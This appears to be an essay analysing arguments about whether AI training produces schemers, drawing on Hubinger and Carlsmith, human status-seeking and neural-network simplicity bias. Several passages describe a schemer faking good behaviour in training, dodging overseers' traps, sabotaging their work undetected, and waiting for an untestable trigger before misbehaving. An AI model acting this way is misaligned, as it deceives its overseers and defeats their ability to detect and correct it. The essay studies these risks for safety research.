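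An AI system's pointer could refer to whatever a certain computer has stored, whatever a certain person says, whatever the person in a certain chair says, or whatever Bob, the head of the company, says. These may all agree in ordinary training, but engineers can separate some of them, for instance by changing what the computer has stored while keeping the instructions the same. Even "the reward" is ambiguous, since it could mean the value of a mathematical function or the state of some transistors. So a pointer needs a referent precise enough to pass every such test, and specifying it that precisely takes bits.

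Hubinger expects training to find the right referent only through a long series of corrections. A schemer can skip them, because it does whatever it believes training rewards. In a footnote to *Scheming AIs*, the report that set out the counting argument, Carlsmith (2023) says he doesn't really understand why training couldn't also skip the corrections, by going directly to a non-schemer's goal that earns a perfect score.

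### Why a schemer might have the shortest description

Hubinger makes the argument about simplicity itself in the part of the talk on *low path dependence*, where he supposes that training ends at the same solution whatever route it takes. (He reaches the same conclusion for training in which the route matters, and which of the two describes real networks is an empirical question.) All three kinds of system have to understand the world and plan well, so he treats their world models and search procedures as equally long and compares only the goals. A built-in goal is as long as a full description of the base objective. A pointer is as long as a description of the simplest referent that always leads to the right behaviour. A schemer needs only the simplest possible long-term goal, such as maximizing the number of gold coins or stamps it has.

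Making the base objective more complicated lengthens the description needed to build it in, and usually the description needed to point to it. The schemer's goal stays the same length. Hubinger concludes that a schemer has the shortest description once the base objective is complicated enough.

Someone in the audience objected that a schemer must be more complex, since it needs its own goal and also has to model the training process. Hubinger answered that the schemer does this extra work when it runs, which makes it slower without making its description longer. Its parameters needn't specify what training rewards, because it can work that out from its world model each time.

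A penalty on running time would therefore disfavor schemers. Hubinger found only a little hope in this, because he thinks strong pressure for speed produces poor systems. His evidence is a curve showing how translation networks' errors on new text change with network size. The error peaks around the size at which a network first becomes able to fit the training data exactly, then falls again for larger networks. Hubinger takes this to mean that the network that fits the data with the least computation is a bad one, and that real-world data follow short rules rather than fast ones.

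The curve is weaker evidence than he suggests. A smaller network uses less computation but also has fewer parameters, so the result is as much evidence against minimising a crude measure of length as against minimising time. A commenter added that computation is always limited, so there should still be some pressure for speed among the systems that generalise well.

### Could an aligned system use the same shortcut?

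Another commenter on the talk argued that the comparison of goals is unfair. A schemer that plans to do well in training has to refer to the training objective somewhere in its reasoning. If its world model holds extra material for this purpose, then the world models aren't equal, and the extra material should count toward the schemer's complexity. If every system's world model already holds that material, an aligned system can use the same reference as its goal. Its goal might be "do what the training process rewards", and it could work out the details when it runs, as the schemer does.

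Hubinger replied that every system needs to know the relevant facts, but that a schemer can build its pointer from them at run time, while an aligned system must have the pointer written into it. The commenter eventually agreed after a conversation with him. If only length counts, the shortest world model may be little more than the laws of physics, with everything else worked out at run time. Such a model stores no concept of what the engineers want, so an aligned system has no short way to point to it. A very simple long-term goal still takes little length to write down, and the reasoning that leads from it to good behaviour in training adds none, because it happens at run time.

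The disagreement is partly about what W contains. The reply seems right for a learner that minimises length and ignores time. It's much less convincing for a neural network, which could never derive an engineer's wishes from the laws of physics in the few thousand steps it has for each output. Any knowledge a network has of what people want is probably at least partly stored rather than derived each time, in which case the commenter's original point applies.

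The schemer may still keep a small advantage. An aligned system's goal has to specify whether to follow the instructions, the reward, the person in the chair or Bob. If a thousand referents are equally easy to describe, specifying one takes about 10 bits. The schemer's goal doesn't have to specify one in advance, because the schemer can look for whichever one its survival depends on. But its goal must concern the distant future, and the commenter pointed out that this isn't obviously simple either, because it requires a world model and a search procedure that can handle long-term plans. Nobody has shown which of these requirements adds more complexity.

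### How much length is at stake

Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things equal, and asks how much simpler. He prefers to measure simplicity by the number of parameters a network uses, because parameters are a resource that training actually has to manage. A simpler goal frees parameters for other work, which could raise the network's score.

*Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a section of the report, first gives an estimate that ignores what the system already knows. Language models like GPT-4 seem to represent many complex concepts with roughly a trillion parameters. If at most 1% of those parameters represent concepts as complex as honesty, and the model has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most about a million parameters. A schemer without the concept of honesty would therefore save at most about a millionth of the network's parameters.

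A schemer has to know what honesty is in order to fake it. Carlsmith therefore takes up a point from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al.), that the complexity that matters is what a goal adds to a good world model. He compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty in Japanese aesthetics. Wabi-sabi may be the harder concept to learn, but once a system has learned both, it isn't clear why making wabi-sabi the goal should take more parameters than making pleasure the goal.

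One possible reason is that the system keeps its concepts in something like a numbered list, with the simpler ones first. Pleasure might be number 15, which takes 4 digits in binary, and wabi-sabi number 125,355, which takes 17. Carlsmith doubts that we should rely on this picture, but he uses it to give what he considers probably the best version of the simplicity argument. Suppose the intended goal is number 12,634 and "get reward" is number 35,364. If any goal among the first hundred would motivate scheming, pointing to it takes at least 7 fewer binary digits than pointing to the intended goal, and at least 9 fewer than pointing to "get reward".

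He also gives a rough upper limit on the saving. Even with 2^50 concepts (about a million billion) to choose from, pointing to one takes at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on how a goal's length affects its chance of being learned. If each extra bit halves that chance, being 50 bits shorter multiplies a goal's odds by about a million billion, and being just 7 bits shorter multiplies them by 128. If length matters only because spare parameters can raise the score slightly, freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion barely raises it. Hubinger assumes the first when he asks how many bits training favours schemers by. He would consider 10 bits manageable, while 10,000 might require a fundamental change in how people train these systems, and he says nobody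 knows the number. Carlsmith mostly assumes the second. Their conclusions are far apart, but their estimates of the gap in length may be similar.

The simplicity argument also implies that if training selects very hard for simple goals, and any long-term goal could lead the system to perform well in training, the system should end up with the simplest long-term goal, even one unrelated to its training. Carlsmith gives the example of a system trained to collect gold coins whose goal becomes maximizing hydrogen, though he doubts this would happen. If whatever matters in training becomes simpler for the system to represent or pursue, a schemer's goal would more likely involve gold. But the intended goal and the reward would then become simpler too, since few things matter more in training.

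Strong pressure toward shorter goals could remove the reason to scheme. On the usual account, a schemer behaves well in training so that training won't change its goal. But if training will keep shortening the goal however well the system behaves, good behaviour can't protect a goal that isn't already the shortest. Hubinger suggested in discussion that a schemer with a longer goal might still comply, reasoning that it could turn out to be the system that training favours. Carlsmith wasn't sure why a system would think so if it could tell that its goal wasn't the simplest.

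### The cost of extra reasoning

A schemer has a simple goal, but it has to do reasoning that an aligned system doesn't need. In a companion section on speed, Carlsmith distinguishes three tasks. The schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal. It has to keep checking whether the moment has come to stop cooperating, which could be hard if its overseers often set traps. If it also tries to sabotage their work in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught. Some of this reasoning may require extra machinery as well as extra time, in which case Hubinger's assumption that the search procedures are equal is false.

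Carlsmith then makes a rough comparison. He assumes a network that can perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and a schemer that needs at least ten of them to decide to play along. The schemer uses about 0.1% of its computation on this decision. It saves at most 0.0001% of its parameters, even on his generous first estimate of a million parameters for honesty. For the schemer to have a net advantage, a given share of parameters would have to matter a thousand times as much as the same share of computation, and he sees no reason to expect this.

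He calls the calculation very initial and hazy, and it may not hold. The network might do the scheming in parallel with useful work, or remember its decision instead of making it again for each input. Both the saving and the extra computation could also be "in the noise" compared with other choices, such as when engineers stop training. A 0.1% loss of computation matters only if training pressure is strong enough to select against it.

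Hubinger expects training to produce schemers by default. In the comments he put the chance at about 90% if people keep scaling reinforcement learning in complex environments indefinitely, and at about 70% for GPT-style language modelling, though he asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously. He was more hopeful about language models because their objective, predicting text, is so simple that a schemer's goal has less of an advantage over it. Carlsmith finds this puzzling because he doesn't see why prediction error should be much simpler than reward.

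Carlsmith thinks the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. He still puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human system that has coherent goals, understands its situation, and has had fairly standard training on varied long-term tasks. Simplicity contributes little to this estimate. He gives more weight to a looser form of the counting argument, which holds that scheming should be taken seriously because so many goals would motivate it.

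Neither analysis fits present systems perfectly. A commenter who later revisited Hubinger's talk pointed out that models now start from a distorted version of human text, which further training modifies, and that they do much of their reasoning in writing. Starting from human text makes it more likely that a network has stored the concepts an aligned system would need. Reasoning in writing gives a schemer far more than 10,000 steps in which to plan, but anyone who reads the reasoning may be able to see the plans.

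### Solomonoff induction

All of this assumes that the competing systems share a world model. Solomonoff induction, which the co-author in the 2019 exchange considered unsafe, makes no such assumption. It predicts using every program that fits the data so far, weighted by the universal prior, which does not depend on running time.

A very short program could therefore simulate a universe with simple laws of physics until intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might realise that someone was using part of their universe to make predictions. They could make those predictions accurate until false ones suited them better. The program also has to specify where in the simulated universe to read off the predictions, but it might still be shorter than a straightforward model of the data. If so, Solomonoff induction would give it more weight than the straightforward model, because Solomonoff induction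 so strongly favours short programs.

The main reply is that no real training process can run programs like this. Carlsmith mentions the argument only in a footnote, where he doubts that such unbounded theoretical arguments deserve much weight, if any. He also sees differences from ordinary scheming, such as the possibility that the beings are simulating the person who uses the predictions. The example counts against the idea that more pressure towards short descriptions is always safer, but it has little bearing on a network with a fixed number of layers, which couldn't simulate a universe.

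### Why more data may not help

Varied data works against a proxy by raising d, the average number of bits needed to correct its mistakes. A schemer that always acts as the base objective requires makes no mistakes to correct, so varied data doesn't raise its d. If its goal takes 10 bits and a pointer to the base objective takes 20, its total stays 10 bits shorter whatever engineers add to the data.

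Data can still influence a system's goal before the system is able to scheme. As Carlsmith notes, a system that doesn't yet understand that it is in training will pursue its long-term goal openly, and training will penalise it whenever doing so lowers the score. Varied data at that stage could leave it with a goal close to the intended one by the time it learns what training is.

Engineers could also set traps, in which a schemer appears to have a safe opportunity to stop cooperating. A schemer that takes it has made a mistake, and its d is no longer zero. Hubinger expects such traps to expose some early schemers. He's less confident about what happens next, because further training could make the system either honest or more careful about when it stops cooperating, and he thinks the second is the smaller change.

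Engineers also can't build some of the tests that would expose a schemer. A schemer could wait to misbehave until it sees a signal that is easy to check but that nobody can produce during training, such as the factors of a particular enormous number. Such a schemer would behave perfectly in every test engineers could give it.

Hubinger concludes that engineers need a way to favour aligned systems that doesn't rely on behaviour alone, and he puts most of his hope in tools for looking inside a network. A penalty on extra reasoning could partly serve the same purpose. Without anything of this kind, the outcome depends on the remaining small differences in length, which could favour either the aligned system or the schemer. If the pointer to the base objective took 10 bits and the schemer's goal took 20, more data would never make the schemer the simpler system.

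## Human status-seeking as a test of the argument

The lengths given for goals so far have been invented, because nobody knows how to count the bits a real system uses to specify a goal. Human evolution partly avoids this problem. Suppose we treat natural selection as the training process and genetic fitness as the base objective. Fitness here is roughly how many copies of a person's genes reach later generations, through her own children and those of her relatives. DNA then carries the specification, and its capacity is known. The 2019 exchange also discussed human goals, especially the desire for high social status.

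### A goal that refers to other people

Hubinger and colleagues used seeking food and avoiding pain as examples of goals that are simple for humans because they relate directly to sensory input. The tongue detects sugar and the nerves in a burnt finger signal pain, so a creature can do both with very little knowledge of the world.

The commenter who had raised the patchwork objection replied that people also want to be fairly high in a status hierarchy and want their partners not to cheat. No sense organ detects status or fidelity. Someone who wants status needs a model of who admires whom and for what, and the details differ between a monastery and a football team. The commenter took this to show that proxies can be extremely complicated, but admitted that an innate model of genetic fitness would have been complicated too.

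The co-author agreed that status was more complicated than food or pain and said it was worth the extra complexity, but didn't think this helped the commenter's case. Training selects goals by its own measure of complexity, which can differ from the measure by which we might hope the base objective is simplest. Food, for example, is a simple goal for a creature with taste buds but a complex one for a process without senses. So even when training favors a more complex goal, we shouldn't usually expect the added complexity to bring it closer to the base objective.

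In one sense, however, caring about status did bring humans closer to the base objective. Suppose our ancestors would have raised 2 surviving children on average if they had cared only about food and pain, and 2.2 if they had also cared about status. Selection would then have favored the extra complexity because it led people to behave in ways that raised their fitness, at least in the places where they lived. But that improvement concerns only the ancestral environment and doesn't determine what a status-seeker will do in a city with contraception and universities.

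Both sides took for granted that status is an expensive goal to specify. Whether it is depends on how genes could specify it.

### How much fits into a genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each takes one of four forms, which can be stored in 2 bits, so the genome holds at most about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. A comment beneath *The heritability of human values* compares our roughly 25,000 genes with the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses. Even at one bit per synapse, the brain would hold about 16,000 times as much as the genome. Genes therefore can't specify every connection in an adult brain, and most of what adults know and want must depend on learning. The same commenter guesses that describing our innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes or desires would take millions or billions.

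Each bit of genetic information that a drive depends on also raises the fitness advantage it needs to survive copying errors. These errors change a given base pair with probability about 1.2 in 100 million per generation. A drive that depends on 10,000 base pairs, and that fails if any of them changes, will break in about one copy in 8,300. Selection can preserve it only if people with the working version have at least about 0.012% more offspring than people with a broken one. At two bits per base pair, this corresponds to a λ in the training formula of about 6 billionths of a person's relative fitness per bit.

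By this calculation, extra DNA reduces fitness so little that a drive that increased the number of offspring by 1% would be a net benefit even if it took up to about 830,000 base pairs to encode. The calculation is rough because it ignores the role of chance in small populations, and the energy and time that a brain spends on thinking. Still, humans probably lack a desire for fitness because it is hard to make DNA refer to an abstract idea at all, not because the desire would have taken too much DNA.

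### How genes could produce a wish for status

Once a system has the right concept, a short pointer to it is enough to specify a complicated goal, but a child's genome is complete at conception, years before she has any concept of status. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that this rules out most direct references to learned concepts. He compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn what trees are, but nobody knows before training which of its circuits will represent them, so the engineer can't write code that reads how many trees the AI believes there are. In the same way, Turner thinks, genes can't specify a circuit that fires when you think someone has higher status than you.

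Genes can specify circuits that respond to sensory input, because sensory nerves arrive at predictable places. A hard-wired detector for cute faces, connected to the cells that carry signals from the retina, would be consistent with his argument.

Turner considers the possible reply that learned concepts also end up in predictable places, and points to people who are blind from birth as evidence against it. Their brains develop very different functional areas, so a circuit wired to the place where sighted people have the concept of a person would miss it. Yet blind people care about others. He first put the chance that evolution had found some other way to reach such concepts below 4%, raised it to 8% after talking with a colleague, and later lowered it to 3%.

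Several commenters thought evolution had produced ways round the problem. One gave the example of imprinting, the process behind Hubinger's duckling example. A crude innate detector for large, persistent, moving things nearby can pick out the right concept while a young bird is learning to recognise its parents. The bird then follows the concept and no longer needs the detector. Another commenter pointed out that animals regulated hunger and responded to danger long before they had a cortex. A newer brain area that learns to predict the body's signals will automatically form concepts tied to them, so genes don't have to specify how to find those concepts.

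Turner replied that imprinting relies on sensory signals, which genes can access, and he asked for evidence that genes can reach abstract concepts through bodily ones. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as access. On all these accounts, genes supply something short and rough, to which learning adds the detail.

#### Byrnes's proposal

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has tried to work out in detail how this could happen for social goals. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex and starts out random, and a steering part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and contains genetically specified rules. The thought that someone has just insulted you is a pattern in the learning part with no label that the steering part could read, yet something must connect it to an innate reaction.

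His simplest example is a fear of spiders. The brainstem contains a crude detector for skittering movements. When it fires, it produces a jolt of arousal and forces your attention onto the spider. A learning circuit then records which thoughts accompany the jolt, so that later the word "spider" or a glimpse of a web can trigger the jolt. Without the forced attention, someone who was daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appeared might learn to fear Taylor Swift.

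Byrnes thinks social goals use the same method with a few more steps:

1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal that means roughly "thinking of another person". Learning extends it to people who aren't present.
2. The signal briefly turns attention away from your own bodily feelings, so the steering part can treat whatever feeling the cortex represents at that moment as the other person's.
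3. A reward circuit makes it pleasant for you when someone you like feels good.
4. This circuit fires most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is often thinking about you. So you also come to enjoy it when people feel good about you.

In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes calls the pleasure in the last step Approval Reward and argues that it leads people to seek prestige and credit, avoid blame and follow norms. He had previously proposed a separate innate drive to feel liked or admired, and in *Social status part 2/2* he suggested that this drive and a drive to feel feared both make people want to lead. He now thinks the drive to feel liked or admired is one part of the broader Approval Reward mechanism. People learn whose approval counts and how to get it. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy the norms of seventeen-year-olds and ignore those of forty-year-olds.

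In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes calls the division into two parts "rock-solid in my mind" but says the specific circuits he proposes for social instincts are speculative and oversimplified at best. As far as he knows, nobody has yet identified the cells that would record whether you regard someone as a friend or an enemy.

#### What this does to the price of status

If something like this is right, status may be a fairly simple goal for genes to specify. They have to specify some detectors, a signal and a reward rule, and most of that machinery also produces compassion. The child learns the model of the social world herself, and she would need it anyway to get by among other people. Genes may therefore not need to encode such models, although the commenter in 2019 was impressed that humans have enough of them "hardcoded into us" to have preferences about status.

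That changes which side the example supports. The commenter argued that a single proxy seldom tracks a complex base objective across many environments. A wish for approval may be one that does, since it can lead people to hunt well in one society and write good papers in another without any change in their genes. The wish for status would then have a short description, which seems long because people usually include what they have learned about how to get status.

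The same method would not work for fitness. A friend's smile comes seconds after the act that earned it, but the number of a person's descendants is known only after her death. Byrnes gives this as one reason why genes could not have made fitness rewarding in itself. He adds that approval has another advantage, because the concept of happiness is involved both in being happy and in recognising that someone else is. An abstract quantity like fitness has no comparable link to anything a newborn brain can detect. So fitness may be much harder for genes to specify than approval, even though a biologist can define it in a sentence.

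### Why selection would reward intermediate goals

Even people who could think about fitness might leave more descendants if they cared about other things. Economists have studied this by modelling natural selection as a designer that chooses people's utility functions (how they rank outcomes) to maximise their number of offspring, but cannot give them all the information that would help.

Robson (2001) argued in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* that people have preferences, rather than behaviour fixed by their genes, because fixed behaviour fails in new situations. Selection can attach values to outcomes that matter in every generation, and a person can then learn which options are likely to lead to them.

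Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, Evolution and Utility*, showed that she should value only offspring if she correctly understands how her actions affect how many she has. If she doesn't, she may do better with a utility function that also rewards things that lead to offspring. Rayo and Robson, in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, modeled how strongly she should value each of those things. In their model, the strength depends on how ignorant she is of the thing's contribution to fitness, rather than being proportional to that contribution.

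A simplified version shows how this works. Let b be the number of surviving children that one unit of status really adds, and let b̂ be the number a woman would estimate from her own experience. If she tries to maximise

```
utility  =  children she expects  +  w · status
```

then the best value for the weight w is b − b̂, which makes up exactly for her mistake.

Suppose b is 0.3 and b̂ is 0.1, and she is deciding whether to share a carcass with her neighbours. Sharing would earn her 2 units of status, but she would give up food worth 0.4 children, which she values correctly. She would gain 0.2 children overall, but she estimates that she would lose 0.2. If w is 0.2, she values the 2 units at 0.6 children and shares the food. If w were 0.3, the same as b, she would count part of the benefit twice and might give up as much as 0.8 children for status worth only 0.6. If she already knew that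 a unit of status was worth 0.3 children, the best w would be zero, however important status was.

Now suppose she lives in a modern city and knows that status there adds nothing to her number of children. Her b̂ is zero, but she has inherited a w of 0.2, so she still gives up as much as 0.2 children for each unit of status. Knowing more doesn't remove the preference, even though it was originally useful because information was lacking.

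These models contain no penalty on description length, and they produce proxies because people lack information. Hubinger and colleagues had a different reason in mind, which was that a child who simply dislikes stubbing her toe avoids a long calculation. Human pursuit of proxies is therefore only weak evidence that pressure for short descriptions leads to proxies. One could reply that people lack information because DNA is a narrow channel, since a genome with enough room might provide correct beliefs instead of preferences. But the models assume that selection can't pass on those beliefs, so they can't show how much the limit on length contributes.

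### Whether status still goes with having children

*Men's Status and Reproductive Success in 33 Nonindustrial Societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) provides the most extensive data on traditional societies. It combines 288 statistical associations from 46 studies. The studies measured men's status by physical strength, hunting ability, wealth or political influence, and their reproductive success by measures such as mating success, fertility and number of surviving children. The overall correlation between status and reproductive success was 0.19. It didn't differ significantly between foragers, herders and farmers, so the connection doesn't seem to have begun with agriculture.

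A correlation of 0.19 means that status accounts for less than 4% of the variation in reproductive success. In other primates, the correlation was 0.80. But even a weak connection can have large effects over thousands of generations. The main problem for the present question is that these studies measured how much status men had, not how much they wanted it. A strong man may have both high status and many children without caring about status. The data also don't cover women.

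In modern societies, pursuing status can conflict with having children. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low Fertility Increases Descendant Socioeconomic Position but Reduces Long-Term Fitness in a Modern Post-Industrial Society*, followed the families of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929. People with high social positions and few children had more successful descendants over four generations, and the benefit of a small family was greatest for those with the highest positions. But neither having few children nor having a high position led to more descendants later on. On average, couples who limited their family to give each child a better start in life had higher-status descendants but fewer of them.

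High status in a modern society doesn't always go with fewer children. Kolk (2023), in *The Relationship between Life-Course Accumulated Income and Childbearing of Swedish Men and Women Born 1940–70*, added up Swedes' incomes between the ages of 20 and 60. Men with higher incomes had more children in every cohort. Among women, the relationship was negative in the oldest cohorts and gradually became positive. Income is only one kind of status, though, and the causes could run in either direction, since fathers may work more because they have children to support.

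Status can also correlate positively with fertility within a society even if it has failed as a proxy. If everyone spends their twenties competing for good jobs, everyone may have fewer children than they could have had, while the winners still have slightly more than the losers. To find out whether wanting status lowers fertility, a study would have to compare otherwise similar people who differ in how much they want status, and none of these three studies did that.

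### The claim that evolution aligned humans with status

People still pursue status with great determination, whatever its effect on fertility. Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, argued that this should make us doubt the usual story that evolution failed to align humans. He wrote that natural selection did a poor job of making people want genetic fitness but a shockingly good job of making many of them want status. People recognise status whether it comes from money, technical skill or military success, and some plan for decades to get it in careers that no ancestor could have imagined.

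Tyre compared status-seeking with male sexual preferences. A man attracted to certain physical features usually stays attracted after learning that the woman is infertile, which suggests that selection gave him a set of specific cues. Tyre couldn't think of a similar set of cues for status. People want prestige even on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. After much criticism, he called his original post badly written and restated the claim more narrowly. He had believed that evolution couldn't make people want fitness because it can only instil goals close to the senses. He now thought status-seeking showed that this explanation was wrong or at least incomplete.

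The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, developed the idea by asking how well evolution broke fitness down into smaller goals, and how well it aligned people with those goals. For the second question, dynomight took seven goals from a psychological model and scored how strongly modern people still pursue each, using numbers dynomight admitted were made up. A 10 meant as strongly as in our evolutionary past. Status got 10, parenting 7 and affiliation (having friends and family) 6, and the average across all seven was 8.2. On the first question, dynomight thought evolution had mostly failed. A man could father far more children by donating sperm than by living any ordinary life, and one Dutch donor may have about a thousand, yet most men don't want to donate.

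Dynomight also reported that understanding where these goals came from had essentially no effect on the wish to pursue them. The woman in the economists' model is in the same position.

#### Objections to the claim

The most common objection was that Tyre had picked status as the target after seeing that humans pursue it, though natural selection didn't favour status for its own sake. One commenter compared this to an AI that comes to want paperclips and gets steadily better at making them. Nobody would call its training surprisingly successful at aligning it with paperclips unless someone had intended it to want them. Tyre conceded that aligning a system with a goal other than the intended one is not a success, but he still found it impressive that genes could connect a person's planning to an abstract idea that she had to learn.

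Others doubted that "status" is a single concept. It can cover both seeking admiration and attaching oneself to people who have it, so almost anything counts as evidence of status-seeking. For example, a man can gain status among his friends by going out with them, or at the office by staying late. Somebody answered that the concept still makes predictions, because most possible actions would not raise a person's status. Fitness, by contrast, has a precise definition, which makes failures to pursue it easy to spot. One commenter described the difference as "counting up" with status and "counting down" with fitness.

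Byrnes objected that a person can seek status without having any concept of it. Suppose Bob wants to sit at the cool kids' table at lunch, and at dinner he dreams of becoming a movie star. An observer would see both as status-seeking, but Bob may see no connection between them. An innate system may mark each imagined future as desirable, and he then plans for each separately. Tyre replied that people's behaviour consistently pursues status across too many circumstances for this to be the whole explanation. Byrnes answered that planning can be just as systematic without a shared concept, just as someone could plan his meals well while thinking of eating meat and eating vegetables as unrelated activities.

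Which of them is right matters for the question of simplicity. If people have a learned concept of status connected to their planning, then genes somehow encode a pointer to it, and a complicated goal can take little information to specify even when nobody knows in advance where the concept will be. If Byrnes is right, genes encode no such pointer, and what looks like one well-aligned goal results from a simpler rule applied in many situations.

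One way to avoid choosing the goal after the fact to fit people's behavior is to look for situations where approval and status don't go together. Byrnes mentions a possible future case, digital companions that flatter their users. Someone whose real goal is to feel admired might be content with one, while someone who wants standing among actual people should find it worthless. If large numbers of people gave up human society for such companions, that would be good evidence that the learned goal was never status itself. Another commenter thought that humans resist substitutes in these areas, since most people find the idea of AI friends or a simulated child horrifying but would happily eat calorie-free sweets.

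Even if Tyre is completely right about status, his example shows only that a proxy goal survived a huge change of environment. Humans would still be pseudo-aligned with fitness, in the 2019 paper's terms, so the example doesn't show that simplicity pressure leads towards the base objective.

### Whether evolution is the right comparison

Some researchers think human learning is a better comparison than evolution. They argue that natural selection shaped how brains learn and the circuits that reward them, but did not act directly on people's goals, which each person acquires from experience. On this view, the reward circuits correspond to the base objective, and the goals a person forms in her lifetime correspond to the learned objectives. One commenter with this view gave human learning about 66% of the weight in forming expectations about AI and evolution about 4%, with the rest going to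 other evidence, such as economics and current results in machine learning. The commenter argued that humans evolved only once, whereas billions of people with slightly different brains and upbringings have each formed their own values.

Byrnes (2020) drew a similar distinction in an earlier essay, *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, between two ways of making a system that plans. In one, a search process tries many whole algorithms, scores each and keeps what works, as evolution does. In the other, engineers write the learning algorithm and let it run once for a long time, while a second system monitors it and sends it rewards. He thinks the human brain is an example of both, because evolution found the whole brain, and within each brain the older parts steer the cortex.

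Within a lifetime, goals seem to follow rewards fairly predictably. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without them, and the commenter expected this to remain true even if that person became vastly more powerful. But people don't simply pursue reward. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure and killed everyone else. Byrnes gives the more ordinary case of a person who avoids a drug because he knows that trying it would make him want it. If the reward circuits provide the base objective, he is pseudo-aligned, but most people would say he is right to avoid the drug.

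Critics replied that this comparison leaves out a large part of the problem, which is finding suitable reward circuits for an AI. Nearly all humans inherit similar circuits, which evolution took a very long time to produce. The commenter answered that engineers have other options, such as training a model on human judgements, and that people born blind develop ordinary human values despite lacking visual rewards. That suggests the details of the rewards may not matter much.

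A separate dispute concerns whether evolution has any single objective to compare with a loss function. Selection favours long fur in a cold climate and short fur in a warm one, so the objective arguably keeps changing. A commenter replied that selection favours the same rule throughout: grow long fur if it's cold and short fur otherwise. Animals can evolve that rule, but it is longer than either half alone, and a species that lives in the cold for long enough tends to lose the unused half. The commenter thought that complexity determines which of the many things that coincide with fitness a species ends up with, and expected training on human values to produce the simplest way to match those values on the training data. This is a version of the proxy argument and has the same gap outside the training data.

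There are at least two reasons why an AI might end up closer to its training objective than humans did to genetic fitness. A person's eventual fitness couldn't be observed early enough to reward, while engineers can often observe and reward the outcome they care about. A newborn also has no concept of fitness that rewards could teach her to value, while a pretrained model may already have a concept of what its engineers want before it receives any reward. But a reward doesn't identify the goal it is meant to teach. A child whose parents applaud her piano practice may grow up to love music, applause or being better than her sister, and her parents may not find out which until she leaves home.

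## Whether neural network training favours simple solutions

The arguments about description length all assume that training favours short descriptions. Evolution has an obvious reason to favour them, because everything it specifies about a brain has to pass through DNA. Hubinger and colleagues call this an *information funnel* and point out that deep learning has no equivalent, since the training algorithm sets each of a network's parameters directly. Any preference for simple solutions in neural networks must therefore have a different source.

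### Possible sources

Networks don't seem to need a penalty on large parameters, the most visible candidate for a pressure towards simplicity, in order to generalise. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, cite experiments in which networks did well on new images without one. Similar networks could also memorise randomly labelled images, which didn't take much longer than learning the real labels, so they were able to find solutions that would do badly on new images.

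It's also doubtful that this penalty favours short descriptions. It mostly makes a function smoother, so that a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output. A tall square wave is easy to describe but not smooth, while a slow random drift is smooth but takes a long time to write down. Rounding a network's parameters to fewer digits shortens the description without making the function any smoother.

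Limited capacity could matter if a network had to save space. But the best network in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* had room to spare: *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that it had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest network that could fit the data. (Language models may be different, since they often train on far more text than they could store.)

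That leaves the architecture, which determines which function each parameter setting produces. Many settings can produce the same function. If simple functions have more settings than complicated ones, a training process that doesn't select for simplicity will still tend to find them. Hubinger's padded programs were more numerous for the same reason.

In some architectures, simple functions don't have more parameter settings than complex ones. For example, if a model only multiplies its input by a square matrix, every setting gives a different function, so no function has more settings than another. In real networks, many settings give the same function, but researchers have to measure how much this redundancy favours simple functions.

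### Setting the parameters at random

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity bias in a very small network, with seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function of them corresponds to a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions.

The researchers set this network's parameters at random, without training it, and recorded which function it computed. They did this up to ten billion times. Some functions came up repeatedly, which would almost certainly not have happened if all 2^128 functions had been equally likely. A function's probability was roughly inversely proportional to its rank by frequency, and if that pattern holds for all the functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because ten billion samples can't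 measure probabilities far below one in ten billion.

As a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, they used *Lempel-Ziv complexity*, which roughly counts the new patterns one meets when reading a string from left to right. File-compression programs use the same idea. All the frequent functions had low complexity, in line with a theoretical bound:

```
P(f)  ≤  2^( −a · K(f) + b )
```

Here P(f) is the probability of the function f, K(f) is its estimated complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a network favours simple functions, the bound describes the form of that preference, but it doesn't prove that the preference exists. Other complexity measures, including the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, gave similar results, though they differed in which regularities they could detect.

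Valle Pérez and colleagues also tested a four-layer image network on 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. They measured complexity by the *critical sample ratio*, an estimate of how densely packed the boundaries between a network's different answers are. Again, the more probable functions were simpler.

These results concern untrained networks. They were applied to trained networks on the assumption that gradient descent picks roughly evenly among the parameter settings that fit the training data.

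### Weakening the preference

A correlation between simplicity and good performance could be due to some other property of networks. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) therefore varied how strongly networks prefer simple functions. They used the same 128-bit functions and complexity measure, but built their ten-layer networks from tanh units, because a wider spread of random starting parameters weakens this preference in such networks.

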